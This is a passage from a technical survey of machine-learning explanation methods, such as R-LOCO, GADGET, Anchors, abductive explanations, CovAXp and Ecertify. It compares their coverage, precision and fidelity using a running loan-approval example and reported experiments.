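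Amoukou and Brunel tested this on three simulated functions where they knew which features each prediction used. The simplest adds X₁ and X₂ when X₆ is zero or negative, and X₃ and X₄ otherwise. They left out the features that define the regions. If a prediction used *k* of the remaining features, they checked how many of those were among the *k* that a method ranked highest. The table gives the average percentage that each method got right over 50 runs.

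| Method | Sums | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Local Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| Global LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |

LIME and Shapley values did about as badly as global LOCO, which gives every case the same ranking. Clustering causes the gap between the first two rows, which is large for the function with products. Nobody knows the true regions of a real model, so R-LOCO users can't check the theorem's condition directly. Amoukou and Brunel suggest looking at how much the losses vary within each cluster. On the simplest function, the average variance was 0.002 when they clustered cases by losses and 0.012 when they clustered by inputs. Clustering by inputs also gave less accurate rankings.

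The comparison is somewhat unfair to Shapley values. They describe how a prediction differs from the average over a population, and the model uses the other formula for some of that population. Giving weight to X₃ when the prediction used only X₁ and X₂ is a mistake only if the values are meant to show which features the model used for this case. But many readers probably interpret Shapley values that way, so the results are still a useful warning.

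R-LOCO can't show whether a variable raises or lowers a prediction, because it uses squared losses, which have no sign. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that outputs X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. The two kinds of case have identical losses, so clustering can't separate them. Amoukou and Brunel propose adding the signed differences to each case's list, which makes the two kinds separable. In the loan example, the losses differ enough to tell most applicants apart, but the averages would still show only that income matters a lot for salaried applicants and less for self-employed ones, not that a higher income counts against the self-employed.

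The evidence from real data is more limited. Amoukou and Brunel trained gradient boosting models on a diabetes dataset and a California housing dataset, then set to zero the features that each method ranked highest. A larger drop in performance suggests a better ranking. R-LOCO performed best on the diabetes data. On the housing data, it was best at picking the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better for the rest.

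### One change that reverses many decisions

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would reverse the model's decision. A group counterfactual gives the same change for many people, and its coverage is the share of rejected people whose decisions the change would reverse.

AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), which Kaivalya Rawal and Himabindu Lakkaraju published in 2020, produces a short set of if-then rules. Each rule picks out a subgroup and recommends a change for its members to make. The algorithm aims to cover many people with few rules and easy changes, while limiting the number of people for whom the recommendation fails. GLOBE-CE, by Dan Ley, Saumitra Mishra and Daniele Magazzeni (2023), instead searches for one direction of change for a whole group, and lets each person move a different distance along it.

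Suppose the bank rejects everyone with a score below 0. It then turns down 350 salaried applicants with below-average incomes and 150 self-employed applicants with above-average incomes. We can work out how many decisions different proposals would reverse:

| Proposed change | Salaried (of 350) | Self-employed (of 150) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 1 | 239 | 0 | 48% |
| Raise income by as much as needed | 350 | 0 | 70% |
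| Salaried: raise income by 1; self-employed: lower it by 1 | 239 | 102 | 68% |
| Switch to the other type of employment | 350 | 150 | 100% |

Letting people move different distances, as GLOBE-CE does, raises coverage from 48% to 70%. No increase in income can help the rejected self-employed applicants, and following the advice to raise it would take them further from approval. A list of rules, such as AReS produces, can give the two groups different advice.

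Coverage is not enough to judge a group counterfactual. The last proposal works for everyone, but changing how one earns a living is a lot to ask of somebody who could have got the loan with a slightly higher income. Reports should therefore give the difficulty of a change alongside its coverage. The denominator is also smaller than for the other explanations in this section, because coverage counts only rejected applicants and leaves out the 500 whom the bank accepted. Anyone with access to the model can verify that a change reverses a decision, but this doesn't establish the person's new score, so the explanation is less informative than a correct formula.

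### Choosing the features and the size of regions

A tree can only separate groups by splitting on a feature that distinguishes them. Herbinger and colleagues prove that GADGET eventually removes all the disagreement, provided that the features available for splitting include every feature that interacts with those it explains. Suppose the bank considers type of employment sensitive and allows splits only on applicants' age, which in this example is unrelated to type of employment. Every age group then has the same mix of slopes, so no split reduces the variance below 1.89.

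Splitting on a stand-in for the missing feature gives a partial result that is easy to misread. Suppose the bank has a flag for people who file business accounts, and it correctly identifies 90% of the self-employed and 90% of the salaried. Splitting on the flag reduces the variance of the slopes from 1.89 to 0.76, an R² of 0.60. The average slope is 1.86 for the 660 people without the flag and −0.38 for the 340 with it. At a tolerance of 0.5, these two lines are right for about 80% of all applicants, but for only about 12 of the 70 salaried people who have the flag. The bank might also conclude that its model penalises people for filing business accounts, even though the flag is not one of the model's inputs.

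Correlated features can lead GADGET to split on the wrong feature even if the right one is available. ICE curves include unlikely inputs, and a model's predictions for those can be erratic. Herbinger and colleagues trained neural networks on data where the feature they were explaining had a correlation of 0.9 with the feature that reversed its effect. With ICE curves, GADGET chose the correct feature for its first split in 70% of 30 runs. With accumulated local effects, which measure how the prediction changes close to each case's actual values, it chose correctly in every run. At correlations up to 0.7, it always chose correctly with either method.

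Adding splits never lowers R² if R² is calculated on the same cases that determined the splits. In the limit, every case is its own region, the disagreement is zero, and the regional explanation consists of 1,000 local ones. The algorithm starts to fit chance patterns in the sample well before that. In another experiment, only two of four features interacted, but GADGET still split on a third feature that was correlated with one of those two, and sometimes on the fourth, which was irrelevant. These splits had more influence with 300 cases than with 500.

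To prevent this, Herbinger and colleagues propose a screening test called PINT. It shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model, and measures how much each feature's curves disagree when the features have no real relationship to the outcomes. After many repetitions, it keeps only the features whose curves disagree more in the original model than in nearly all the retrained ones. With the test, GADGET used only the two interacting features, and its trees were smaller but explained about as much of the disagreement. However, PINT requires retraining the model perhaps 100 times, which would be impractical for a very large one. A precaution that needs less computation is to leave some cases out of the search for regions and then check each region's explanation on them.

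### Overlapping regions that disagree

The regions that REPID, GADGET and CohEx produce don't overlap, so each case has one explanation per feature. Other regional explanations can overlap, including those from VINE and those that people write for groups they choose.

Suppose one analyst explains the loan model for salaried applicants and another explains it for applicants under 30. Of the 100 applicants under 30, 90 are self-employed and 10 are salaried. The first analyst reports that the score is 2*x* and is right about every salaried applicant. The second reports that it is −*x* and is right about roughly 91 of the 100 applicants under 30. Each explanation looks good on its own population, but they conflict on whether a higher income helps or hurts the ten young salaried applicants.

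N'guessan and Kim (2026), in *SEAM*, study this problem in scientific modelling, where researchers often build separate models for neighbouring regions, seasons or sets of sensors. Each model can pass its own checks and still contradict its neighbour where they meet. They list four causes:

- researchers build the regional models independently;
- conditions change between regions, for example when two seasonal models both have to extrapolate to the weeks between the seasons;
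- faulty sensors in one region lead its model to infer the wrong physics;
- a learned model receives unfamiliar inputs, and its outputs look plausible in each region but don't fit together.

SEAM measures the conflict between explanations of overlapping regions by working out what each one implies for the overlap and comparing the results. An accuracy score that uses only data from inside one region can't reveal this conflict. SEAM then tests possible causes by restricting what may change. For instance, if faulty sensors caused the disagreement, some correction to the sensor readings alone should remove all of it.

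Their subject is mostly physical systems, so the parallel with explanations of a single machine-learning model is only an analogy. Two explanations of a model can be compared in the same way on the cases they both cover, and resolving a conflict is easier because anyone with access to the model can run it on the disputed cases. Running it on the ten young salaried applicants would show that 2*x* is correct for them. The second analyst could then restrict their explanation to self-employed applicants under 30, which would lower its claimed coverage from 100 people to 90 and make it correct for all 90.

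## How far a rule found for one case applies

An if-then rule that explains one case also applies to every other case that meets its conditions. It is therefore a regional explanation, and its conditions describe the region. Anyone with a dataset can count the cases the rule covers and check how often it is right. A search that starts from a single case doesn't have to divide up the whole population first, but the rule it finds may cover hardly any other cases.

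### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Anchors*. An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies and under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction, whatever the other features are. For example, if a model that classifies film reviews almost always predicts a positive review when "not" and "bad" both appear, those two words are the anchor for "This movie is not bad".

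Let *x* be the case, *f* the model, and *D* a distribution of altered versions of *x*. For a rule *A*, let A(*z*) be 1 if an input *z* meets its conditions and 0 otherwise. Then

precision(A) = the probability that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), for *z* drawn from *D* among the inputs with A(*z*) = 1

coverage(A) = the probability that A(*z*) = 1, for *z* drawn from *D*

Anchors looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that satisfy

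P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. The threshold τ concerns how often the rule is right, while δ limits the risk that a bad rule passes because of an unlucky sample. The search has five steps:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each rule kept so far by one more condition that is true of *x*. Drop any extended rule that covers no more than the best anchor found so far, because further conditions can only narrow it.
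3. Sample inputs that meet the remaining candidates, run the model on them, and keep the ten candidates that seem most precise.
4. Test these ten against the threshold, drawing more samples where the result is uncertain. If a rule passes and has wider coverage than the best anchor so far, it replaces it.
5. Return to step 2 until no candidates are left.

Each sample requires running the model, so step 3 uses a procedure called KL-LUCB to choose which candidates to sample. It comes from research on "bandit" problems, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. KL-LUCB keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision. In its simplest form, which selects a single candidate, it repeatedly draws one more input for the current best candidate and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when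 that other candidate's upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the best candidate's lower bound. Clearly bad candidates get few samples, and with at least 95% probability the selected candidate's precision is within 0.1 of the best available.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *MAnchors* that the search can still take several hours for one explanation in some settings. To speed it up, they store the broad, imprecise rules that the search passes through on its way to an anchor, then adapt them to similar cases, for example by replacing "best" with "nice". This cut the number of samples by 87% when explaining predictions by the language model Llama 3 8B.

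In the loan example, suppose the bank approves everyone with a score of at least 0, and we want an anchor for a salaried applicant with *x* = 1. The available conditions are "salaried" and "above-average income". The model approves 50% of salaried applicants and 70% of applicants with above-average incomes, so neither condition is enough alone. A rule that requires both has a precision of 100% and covers 350 of the 1,000 applicants.

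With a threshold of 65%, "above-average income" would meet it without further conditions and cover 500 applicants. But it would be right about only 350 of them, the same 350 that the longer rule covers. Claimed coverage would rise from 35% to 50%, while verified coverage would stay at 35%.

Cases near the model's decision boundary have very narrow anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues show one for a man with a predicted 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. It has nine conditions, including his age band, occupation, race and country, because almost any change to his details reversed the prediction.

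### Precision on altered inputs

Both formulas depend on *D*, which differs from the population. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues draw rows from a dataset and overwrite the features the rule mentions. This breaks any correlation between those features and the rest. Suppose all 300 self-employed applicants and 200 of the salaried ones had above-average incomes. The rule "above-average income, so approved" would be right for the 200 salaried people among those 500, or 40%. Anchors would give above-average incomes to rows drawn from all 1,000 applicants, 70% of whom are salaried, and estimate a precision of 70%.

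For text, the 2018 method replaces words with similar words of the same part of speech. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) point out in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that, by default, the official implementation instead replaces each word outside the anchor, with probability 1/2, by a placeholder for an unknown word. It also minimises the length of the rule rather than maximising its coverage, since calculating coverage can take a lot of computation and requires a collection of texts. Ribeiro and colleagues had used the same objective in 2016, reasoning that longer rules cover less.

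Lopardo and Garreau (2022) note in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* that the two objectives are equivalent with this way of sampling. If each word is kept with probability 1/2, all *k* words of an anchor are kept in (1/2)^*k* of the altered copies, whichever words they are. The pairs "not, bad" and "soufflé, collapsed" would both have a coverage of 1/4, although far more reviews contain the first pair. Coverage in this sense does not indicate how many real texts the rule applies to.

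A rule with high measured precision can also fail on real texts. Lopardo and Garreau built a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". When a review contained "very" four times, the anchor included both words. When they added a fifth "very", the anchor included only "good". Each copy of "very" has an even chance of being removed from a sample, so at least one of four copies remains in 1 − 1/16 = 93.75% of the samples, just under the threshold, while at least one of five remains in 96.9%. The resulting rule, that "good" is enough for a positive label, is false for every real review that contains "good" without "very".

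Other rule methods have a similar problem. In *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, Bobek and Nalepa (2023) examined LORE and EXPLAN, which fit a decision tree to inputs generated around the case being explained. Some branches of these trees depended entirely on generated inputs, so they described no real cases. Bobek and Nalepa's method, LUX, relies mainly on clusters of real data and generates few inputs.

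### How many real cases an anchor covers

For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on real cases. They found an anchor for each case in a validation set, then applied each anchor to a separate test set. The table gives the average share of test cases that one anchor covered.

| Prediction task | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 10.7% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
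| Reoffending | 6.8% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Bad loans | 28.6% | 28.4% | 16.6% |

Average precision on the test cases was between 93.4% and 99.7%, so overwriting features did little harm here. But coverage was disappointing. An anchor for the neural network that predicted reoffending applied to only about one case in 90, although a few well-chosen anchors can together cover many more.

Two anchors with opposite predictions may apply to the same case. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely because anchors are so precise. If both rules are at least 95% precise on real cases, their overlap can't exceed 5% of the cases the first covers plus 5% of those the second covers, because at least one rule is wrong about every case in the overlap. If each covers 100 cases, they can conflict on at most ten. This limit doesn't hold if the 95% refers only to altered inputs.

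### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues propose two measures of whether an explanation given for one case is right about others. Let e(*x*) be the explanation that a method gives for case *x*, and let μ be the distribution of cases that the model receives in use. Then

consistency at *x* = the probability that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), for *x′* drawn from μ among the cases with e(*x′*) = e(*x*)

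sufficiency at *x* = the probability that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), for *x′* drawn from μ among the cases to which e(*x*) applies

Consistency uses the cases that received the same explanation. Sufficiency uses all the cases for which the explanation is true, even if the method explained them differently. A method's overall value on each measure is the average over cases drawn from the distribution μ.

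Suppose a model identifies the type of landscape in a photograph. It labels one picture "savannah", and an explanation method gives the explanation "contains a zebra". Of 100 pictures that contain a zebra, 60 receive this explanation, and the model labels all 60 as savannah. The other 40 receive the explanation "contains a baobab tree", and the model labels ten of these as forest. The zebra explanation has a consistency of 100%, because all the pictures that received it have the same label. Its sufficiency is 90%, because ten of the 100 pictures with zebras have a different label.

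An if-then rule has an explicit scope, so anyone can check whether a case meets its conditions. The explanation e(*x*) applies to exactly the cases the rule covers, so sufficiency at *x* is the rule's precision on the population. The method's sufficiency is the average precision of its rules, counting each rule once for every case that receives it as an explanation, however many cases the rule covers. A method could therefore have perfect sufficiency with rules that each cover a single case.

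Dasgupta and colleagues show the trade-off between precision and coverage with two anchors for one 38-year-old farm worker in a set of census records. With a precision threshold of 0.5, the anchor applied to 7,438 people in the test data, and the model made the same prediction for 7,049 of them, a sufficiency of 95%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 added conditions to the anchor. Sufficiency rose to 98%, but the anchor applied to only 1,690 people. Both anchors had a consistency of 100%, so consistency alone would not have distinguished them.

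Consistency and sufficiency both depend on the population. Suppose a method gives "above-average income" as the explanation for every loan applicant whose income is above average. For an approved applicant, both measures are 70%, because the bank approves 350 of the 500 applicants with above-average incomes. If there were 300 salaried applicants and 700 self-employed ones, both would be 30%. In an experiment on the census data, Dasgupta and colleagues created two populations with different shares of high earners. Of the four methods tested, Anchors was the most consistent in one population and SHAP in the other.

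Nobody can check the consistency of an explanation that only one case received, because there is no second case to compare it with. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that collecting more data can't always solve this. They construct two methods that, on any finite sample, give the same explanations as each other and a different explanation for each case. Yet one method has a consistency of 100% and the other 50%. SHAP's values add up to the prediction minus a constant, so two cases with the same values must have the same prediction. Its consistency is therefore perfect in theory, but it is hard to confirm in practice because few cases share exactly the same values.

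A rule given as the explanation for only one case can still be tested for sufficiency if other cases in the sample meet its conditions. If none do, the estimator used by Dasgupta and colleagues scores it as zero. For a method that explains a film review by highlighting every word, the estimate was 0, although the true sufficiency is 1. Anchors scored 0.61 on the same task, well below a precision of 0.95, but the 0.61 reflects both rules that were wrong about other reviews and rules that applied to no others. Reliable estimates need many more cases than there are distinct explanations. For a decision tree with 2,048 leaves that served as its own explanation, the estimate from 4,300 cases reached only 0.9, although the true value was 1.

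### Rules that guarantee the prediction

If a rule has no exceptions, its precision is 100% in every population. An *abductive explanation* is a set of the case's features, *S*, with exactly this property:

for every possible input *z*: if *z*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for all features *i* in *S*, then *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)

The set must also be irreducible, meaning the guarantee no longer holds if any feature is removed. Programs derive such sets logically from the model's structure, without sampling.

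A rule can be guaranteed to hold and still cover few of a model's predictions. For the salaried applicant with *x* = 1, the abductive explanation is "salaried, and income exactly one standard deviation above average", which may cover nobody else. The anchor "salaried, with above-average income" is just as certain and covers 350 people. For wide coverage, a rule's conditions have to be as general as possible, as well as few.

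PyXAI, a library for explaining tree-based models, computes such explanations under the name "coverage reasons". PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons* describes a small random forest that approves a loan if the applicant earns more than $20,000 or has a permanent job. Two of its three trees also test whether income exceeds $30,000. For an applicant with a permanent job who earns $33,000, any one of three conditions guarantees approval: income above $20,000, income above $30,000, or a permanent job. Income above $30,000 is not a coverage reason, because everyone who earns more than $30,000 also earns more than $20,000.

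The other two are both coverage reasons, since neither group contains the other. If 60% of applicants earned more than $20,000 and 30% had permanent jobs, the income reason would cover twice as many people. PyXAI doesn't compare these shares. The reason it returns depends on the order in which it processes the features, and by default it returns the permanent-job reason. "Most general" here means that no other explanation covers all the same cases plus others, which is a weaker property than having the highest coverage in the population.

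Coverage reasons can also be long. For one applicant in an Australian credit dataset, PyXAI explained the prediction of a 100-tree forest with conditions on nine of the 14 features. One condition requires a specific value out of 14 and another requires one out of eight, so the rule probably covers few other applicants.

The guarantee normally extends to every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024) proposes leaving out inputs that violate known constraints and comparing explanations by the set of cases they explain. This makes some explanations much harder to compute. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva note that even without such constraints, methods for collections of trees often fail as the trees become deeper and more numerous. Takemura and Inoue give up the guarantee in *Generating Global and Local Explanations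 for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024). They select rules from the paths through the trees and let users state which properties they prefer, such as wide coverage.

### Guarantees that hold on a sample

A compromise is to require that a rule has no exceptions in a sample of cases. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) does this with an algorithm called CovAXp, which needs only the model's predictions. For each sampled case with a different prediction from the case being explained, CovAXp lists the features on which the two cases differ. A rule excludes all these sampled cases if it includes at least one feature from each list. CovAXp adds features to the rule one at a time, preferring those that appear on many lists and whose values are common among cases with the same prediction.

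The "coverage" in its name therefore refers to a score for features, and a rule built this way doesn't necessarily cover many cases. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with nine cases and five yes-or-no features, A to E. The case to explain has "yes" for all five, and three of the nine cases, including this one, have its prediction. Applying the rules from their example to the nine cases gives these counts:

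| Method | Features in the rule | Cases covered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | A, B, E | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MinAXp (shortest rule without exceptions) | A, C, D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| CovAXp | A, B, C, E | 1 | 1 | 0 |

CovAXp's rule covers only the case it explains, but it did better on real data. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues explained predictions of random forests on 35 datasets and averaged the results over 322 cases. They also tested FastAXp, which quickly finds an irreducible rule without trying to make it short. In the table below, coverage is the share of sampled cases with the same prediction that the rule applied to.

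| Method | Conditions | Coverage | Precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 4.16 | 26% | 97% | 62 |
| MinAXp | 2.36 | 10% | 100% | 1.36 |
| FastAXp | 3.44 | 5% | 100% | 0.15 |
| CovAXp | 2.48 | 13% | 100% | 0.11 |

Anchors' rules covered twice as many cases as CovAXp's because they allowed a few exceptions. Anchors' rules were also longer on average, partly because a few were extremely long, so length is an unreliable substitute for coverage when comparing methods. The other three methods had perfect precision because they built their rules to have no exceptions in the sample. The researchers measured precision on that same sample, so new cases could still include exceptions.

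CovAXp can also produce shorter rules by allowing some exceptions. The user sets a minimum true negative rate, the share of cases with other predictions that the rule excludes. With the minimum set to 96%, the average rate for Anchors, CovAXp's rules were shorter than Anchors' rules on 30 of 34 datasets. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues don't report how many cases these shorter rules covered.

A high true negative rate doesn't ensure high precision if the explained prediction is rare. Suppose a model makes that prediction for 100 of 1,000 cases, and a rule covers 26 of them. A true negative rate of 96% allows the rule to cover 36 of the other 900 too. The rule would then be right about 26 of the 62 cases it covers, a precision of 42%. Anyone who relaxes this setting should check precision separately.

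### One set of features for all cases

The sufficient features can differ from case to case. In 2024, Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz asked in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* whether it is harder to find a small set that is sufficient for one case or a set that is sufficient for all of them. A set is sufficient for all cases if knowing the values of its features always determines the prediction, whatever those values are. They found that the answer depends on the type of model:

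| Model | Smallest set for one case | Smallest set for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Easy | Hard |
| Decision tree | Hard | Easy |
| Neural network | Harder | Hard |

A task is "easy" if an algorithm can always finish it in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and "hard" if no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Both tasks are hard for neural networks, but the task for one case belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder.

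With yes-or-no features, only one smallest set of features determines the prediction in every case. It contains exactly those features that can change some prediction when nothing else changes. If it left one out, two inputs could have the same values for every feature in the set and still get different predictions. But a single case can have several smallest sets that determine its prediction, as in PyXAI's loan example.

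In a linear classifier, we know how much changing each feature of a given case could lower the score. To find the smallest set of features for that case, we keep the ones that could lower the score most, until changing all the others together can't reverse the decision. To find the set for all cases, we have to know whether a feature with a small weight ever matters. It matters only if some combination of the other features' values brings the score very close to the threshold, and there may be exponentially many combinations to check.

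In a decision tree, a feature matters if inputs that differ only in that feature can reach two leaves with different predictions. An algorithm can test this quickly by checking every pair of leaves. A set of features that explains one case must include, for every leaf with a different prediction, at least one feature on which the case departs from the path to that leaf. This is the same kind of problem as the one in CovAXp, which uses lists of differing features, and finding the smallest solution is hard.

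A set of features that is sufficient for all cases has perfect coverage, but it only shows which features determine the predictions, not what the predictions are. For the loan model, the set is income and type of employment, and an applicant can't learn from it whether a higher income would help.

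## How far local feature weights apply

Feature weights show whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the prediction, which a set of sufficient features doesn't show. A salaried loan applicant who learns that their score is 2*x*, where *x* is income, knows that a higher income would help. They don't learn which other applicants this is true of, because weights, unlike an if-then rule, don't include conditions for when they apply. The formula gives a score for every applicant, even when that score is wrong. LIME has a setting that controls how quickly inputs lose influence as they get farther from the one being explained, but the list of weights doesn't show it.

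Until someone states the region where a list of weights is meant to apply, it is unclear which predictions the weights are supposed to cover. Anyone with access to the model can still test them on other cases.

### Reusing one applicant's weights for everyone

Suppose a local method explains the score of a salaried applicant with *x* = 1 by varying only their income, and finds a slope of 2. Applied to all 1,000 applicants, this explanation is the line 2*x* from the comparison of whole-model explanations. It was right for about 74% of them, while the best global line, 1.1*x*, was right for 35%.

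The global line still has the smaller mean squared error, 1.89. The formula 2*x* has a mean squared error of 0 among salaried applicants and 9 among self-employed ones, or 0.3 × 9 = 2.70 overall. The table also includes the explanation of a self-employed applicant and a looser tolerance.

| Formula used for everyone | Mean squared error | Right at tolerance 0.5 | Right at tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
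| 2*x* (from a salaried applicant) | 2.70 | 74% | 85% |
| −*x* (from a self-employed applicant) | 6.30 | 39% | 65% |
| 1.1*x* (best global line) | 1.89 | 35% | 88% |

Even the self-employed applicant's explanation is right for slightly more people than the global line, although its mean squared error is more than three times as large. At a tolerance of 2, the global line covers the most people, because it is moderately wrong about many of them, while 2*x* is exactly right for some and often badly wrong for the rest. Average fidelity and coverage can therefore rank the same explanations differently, and the ranking by coverage can change with the tolerance. 2*x* suits someone who wants correct scores for as many applicants as possible, and 1.1*x* suits someone who mainly wants to avoid very large errors.

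### Testing weights near the case

Researchers rarely test a local explanation on the whole population, since its makers only intended it for inputs close to the case. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, use a measure called *neighbourhood fidelity*. Let *f* be the model, and let *g*(*a*, *b*) be the output that the explanation of input *a* implies for input *b*. Averaged over the population,

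neighbourhood fidelity = the average of (*f*(*x′*) − *g*(*x*, *x′*))², for a case *x* from the population and a random input *x′* near *x*

Despite its name, this measures error, so lower values are better. A cruder version, point fidelity, compares the explanation with the model only at *x*.

The result depends heavily on how widely the inputs *x′* spread around the case. For example, if a model outputs the square of its input and the explanation for each case is the tangent to the curve there, the tangent is off by *d*² at a distance *d* from the case. If the distances follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, neighbourhood fidelity is 3σ⁴, which is 0.0003 for σ = 0.1 and 3 for σ = 1. The same explanations can therefore look nearly perfect or very poor, depending on the σ the tester chooses.

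Local feature weights also apply over a wider range of inputs for some models than for others, and developers can train a model to widen that range. ExpO, a method from Plumb and colleagues, samples inputs around each training case, fits a linear formula to the model's outputs there, and adds the formula's error to the quantity that training minimises. On regression tasks, this reduced the error of local explanations by at least about 25%, and often by more than half, while the models' predictions stayed about as accurate or improved. The test neighbourhoods had a spread of only 0.1, on features with a standard deviation of 1, so the gains were measured only for inputs very close to each case.

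### Testing on realistic cases

Neighbourhood fidelity starts from real cases but tests their explanations on altered inputs, many of which could never occur. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, propose swapping the two roles:

mirrored neighbourhood fidelity = the average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*, *x*))², for a case *x* from the population and a random input *x′* near *x*

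This test measures how well the explanations of nearby inputs predict the model's output for a real case. The explained inputs may be unrealistic, but the test compares the predictions only with the model's outputs for realistic cases.

A model with two features shows why this matters. In every real case the second feature is 0, and the model computes

*f* = *x*₁ − β × *x*₁ × *x*₂²

On real cases the last term vanishes, so the output is *x*₁ and the correct weight for *x*₁ is 1. If someone fits a linear explanation to altered inputs in which both features vary around the case with a standard deviation of 1, the average of *x*₂² is 1 and the best weight for *x*₁ is 1 − β. With β = 10 the weight is −9, so a reader would conclude that raising *x*₁ sharply lowers the output, although it raises the output in every real case. Collecting more altered inputs wouldn't help, because this is already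 the best linear fit to them. Choosing weights by the mirrored measure gives a weight of 1, because that fit uses only real cases.

With the mirrored measure, explanations of rare cases are biased towards the model's behaviour on more common ones, because few real cases lie close by. Li and colleagues warn that this could be serious in medical diagnosis, where rare cases may matter most. The measure also can't separate features that always move together. If a third feature always equals *x*₁, then *x*₁, *x*₃ and even −*x*₁ + 2*x*₃ are equally good explanations of the model above, although it never uses *x*₃. Tests on altered inputs would show that *x*₃ has no effect. The mirrored measure is therefore better for anticipating the model's predictions on other real cases, but poor for identifying which features the model depends on.

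### Neighbourhood width and unseen cases

Some methods, such as MAPLE, fit all their explanations to one shared sample of real cases, counting the cases nearest to each input most. LIME's users can generate as many altered inputs as they like, but a shared sample is limited, and weights can fit chance patterns in it. Li and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the explanations can be on new cases. With high probability over the choice of a sample of *m* cases,

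mirrored error on new cases ≤ mirrored error on the sample + a constant × ρ × *R* × ln *m*

*R* measures how well the simple formulas can fit random noise, and for linear formulas it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*. The *disjointedness factor* ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods of the sampled cases overlap. If *p*ᵢ is the probability density of the neighbourhood around case *i*,

ρ = ∫ √( (1/*m*) Σ *p*ᵢ(*x′*)² ) d*x′*

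If all the neighbourhoods are identical, the square root reduces to their shared density, which integrates to 1, so ρ = 1. If no two neighbourhoods overlap, only one density is non-zero at any point, so each of the *m* neighbourhoods contributes 1/√*m* and ρ = √*m*. Because ρ then grows as fast as *R* shrinks, a larger sample no longer improves the guarantee.

Li and colleagues also work out a simplified case in between, with uniform neighbourhoods that each contain the same share *s* of the population, so that ρ equals 1/√*s*. With 10,000 sampled cases and neighbourhoods that each hold 1% of the population, ρ is 10, and ρ/√*m* is 10/100 = 0.1. Each neighbourhood then contains 100 sampled cases on average, and a single formula fitted to 100 cases would have the same value. So apart from the logarithm, the penalty depends on how many sampled cases are available to fit each explanation.

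Widening the neighbourhoods reduces this penalty, but simple formulas then fit less well because they have to match the model over a larger region. Li and colleagues examined this trade-off by training neural networks on several standard regression datasets. They fitted linear explanations to half of the held-out cases and tested them on the other half. As the neighbourhoods widened, the error on the fitting cases rose steadily, while the error on the test cases fell over some range of widths. The gap between the two errors shrank on most datasets. A developer who chose the width using only the fitting cases would therefore make the neighbourhoods too narrow.

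They also found widths at which ρ grew roughly as *m*^0.2 instead of *m*^0.5 without a sharp rise in error, so the guarantee improves with more data on datasets like these. For images and other inputs with very many features, practical neighbourhoods barely overlap and the bound becomes useless. The bound also assumes that the model was not trained on the data used to fit the explanations. It limits only the average error over many explanations, so it gives no guarantee about any single list of weights a user receives.

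### The largest box in which an explanation holds

Ecertify, which Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, introduce, does attach a region to a single explanation. It looks for the largest box around a case in which the explanation meets a fidelity threshold for every input. The box extends the same distance, its half-width, in both directions along every feature. Fidelity at an input is 1 minus the absolute difference between the model's output and the output the weights imply, so a threshold of 0.75 amounts to a tolerance of 0.25. The search needs only the ability to run the model:

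1. Choose a first half-width, and sample inputs from that box.
2. If every sampled input meets the threshold, count the box as certified. Double the half-width, or go halfway to the upper limit if an earlier failure has set one.
3. If an input fails, use its position as the new upper limit, and try the half-width midway between the last certified box and that limit.
4. Sample only from the shell between the last certified box and the new one, and return to step 2.
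5. Stop after a fixed number of boxes and report the largest certified one.

Suppose there is a single feature, and half-widths of 1 and 2 pass, but at 4 the search finds a failure at a distance of 3.6. The search then tries a half-width of 2.8 and, if that passes, 3.2.

There are three ways to distribute the queries within a shell. The uniform strategy samples the whole shell evenly. The incremental strategy picks random centres and samples a cloud of inputs around each, doubling the number of centres each round. The adaptive strategy also starts from random centres, but repeatedly ranks them by the lowest fidelity sampled around each and drops the top half, so that more queries go where the explanation seems weakest.

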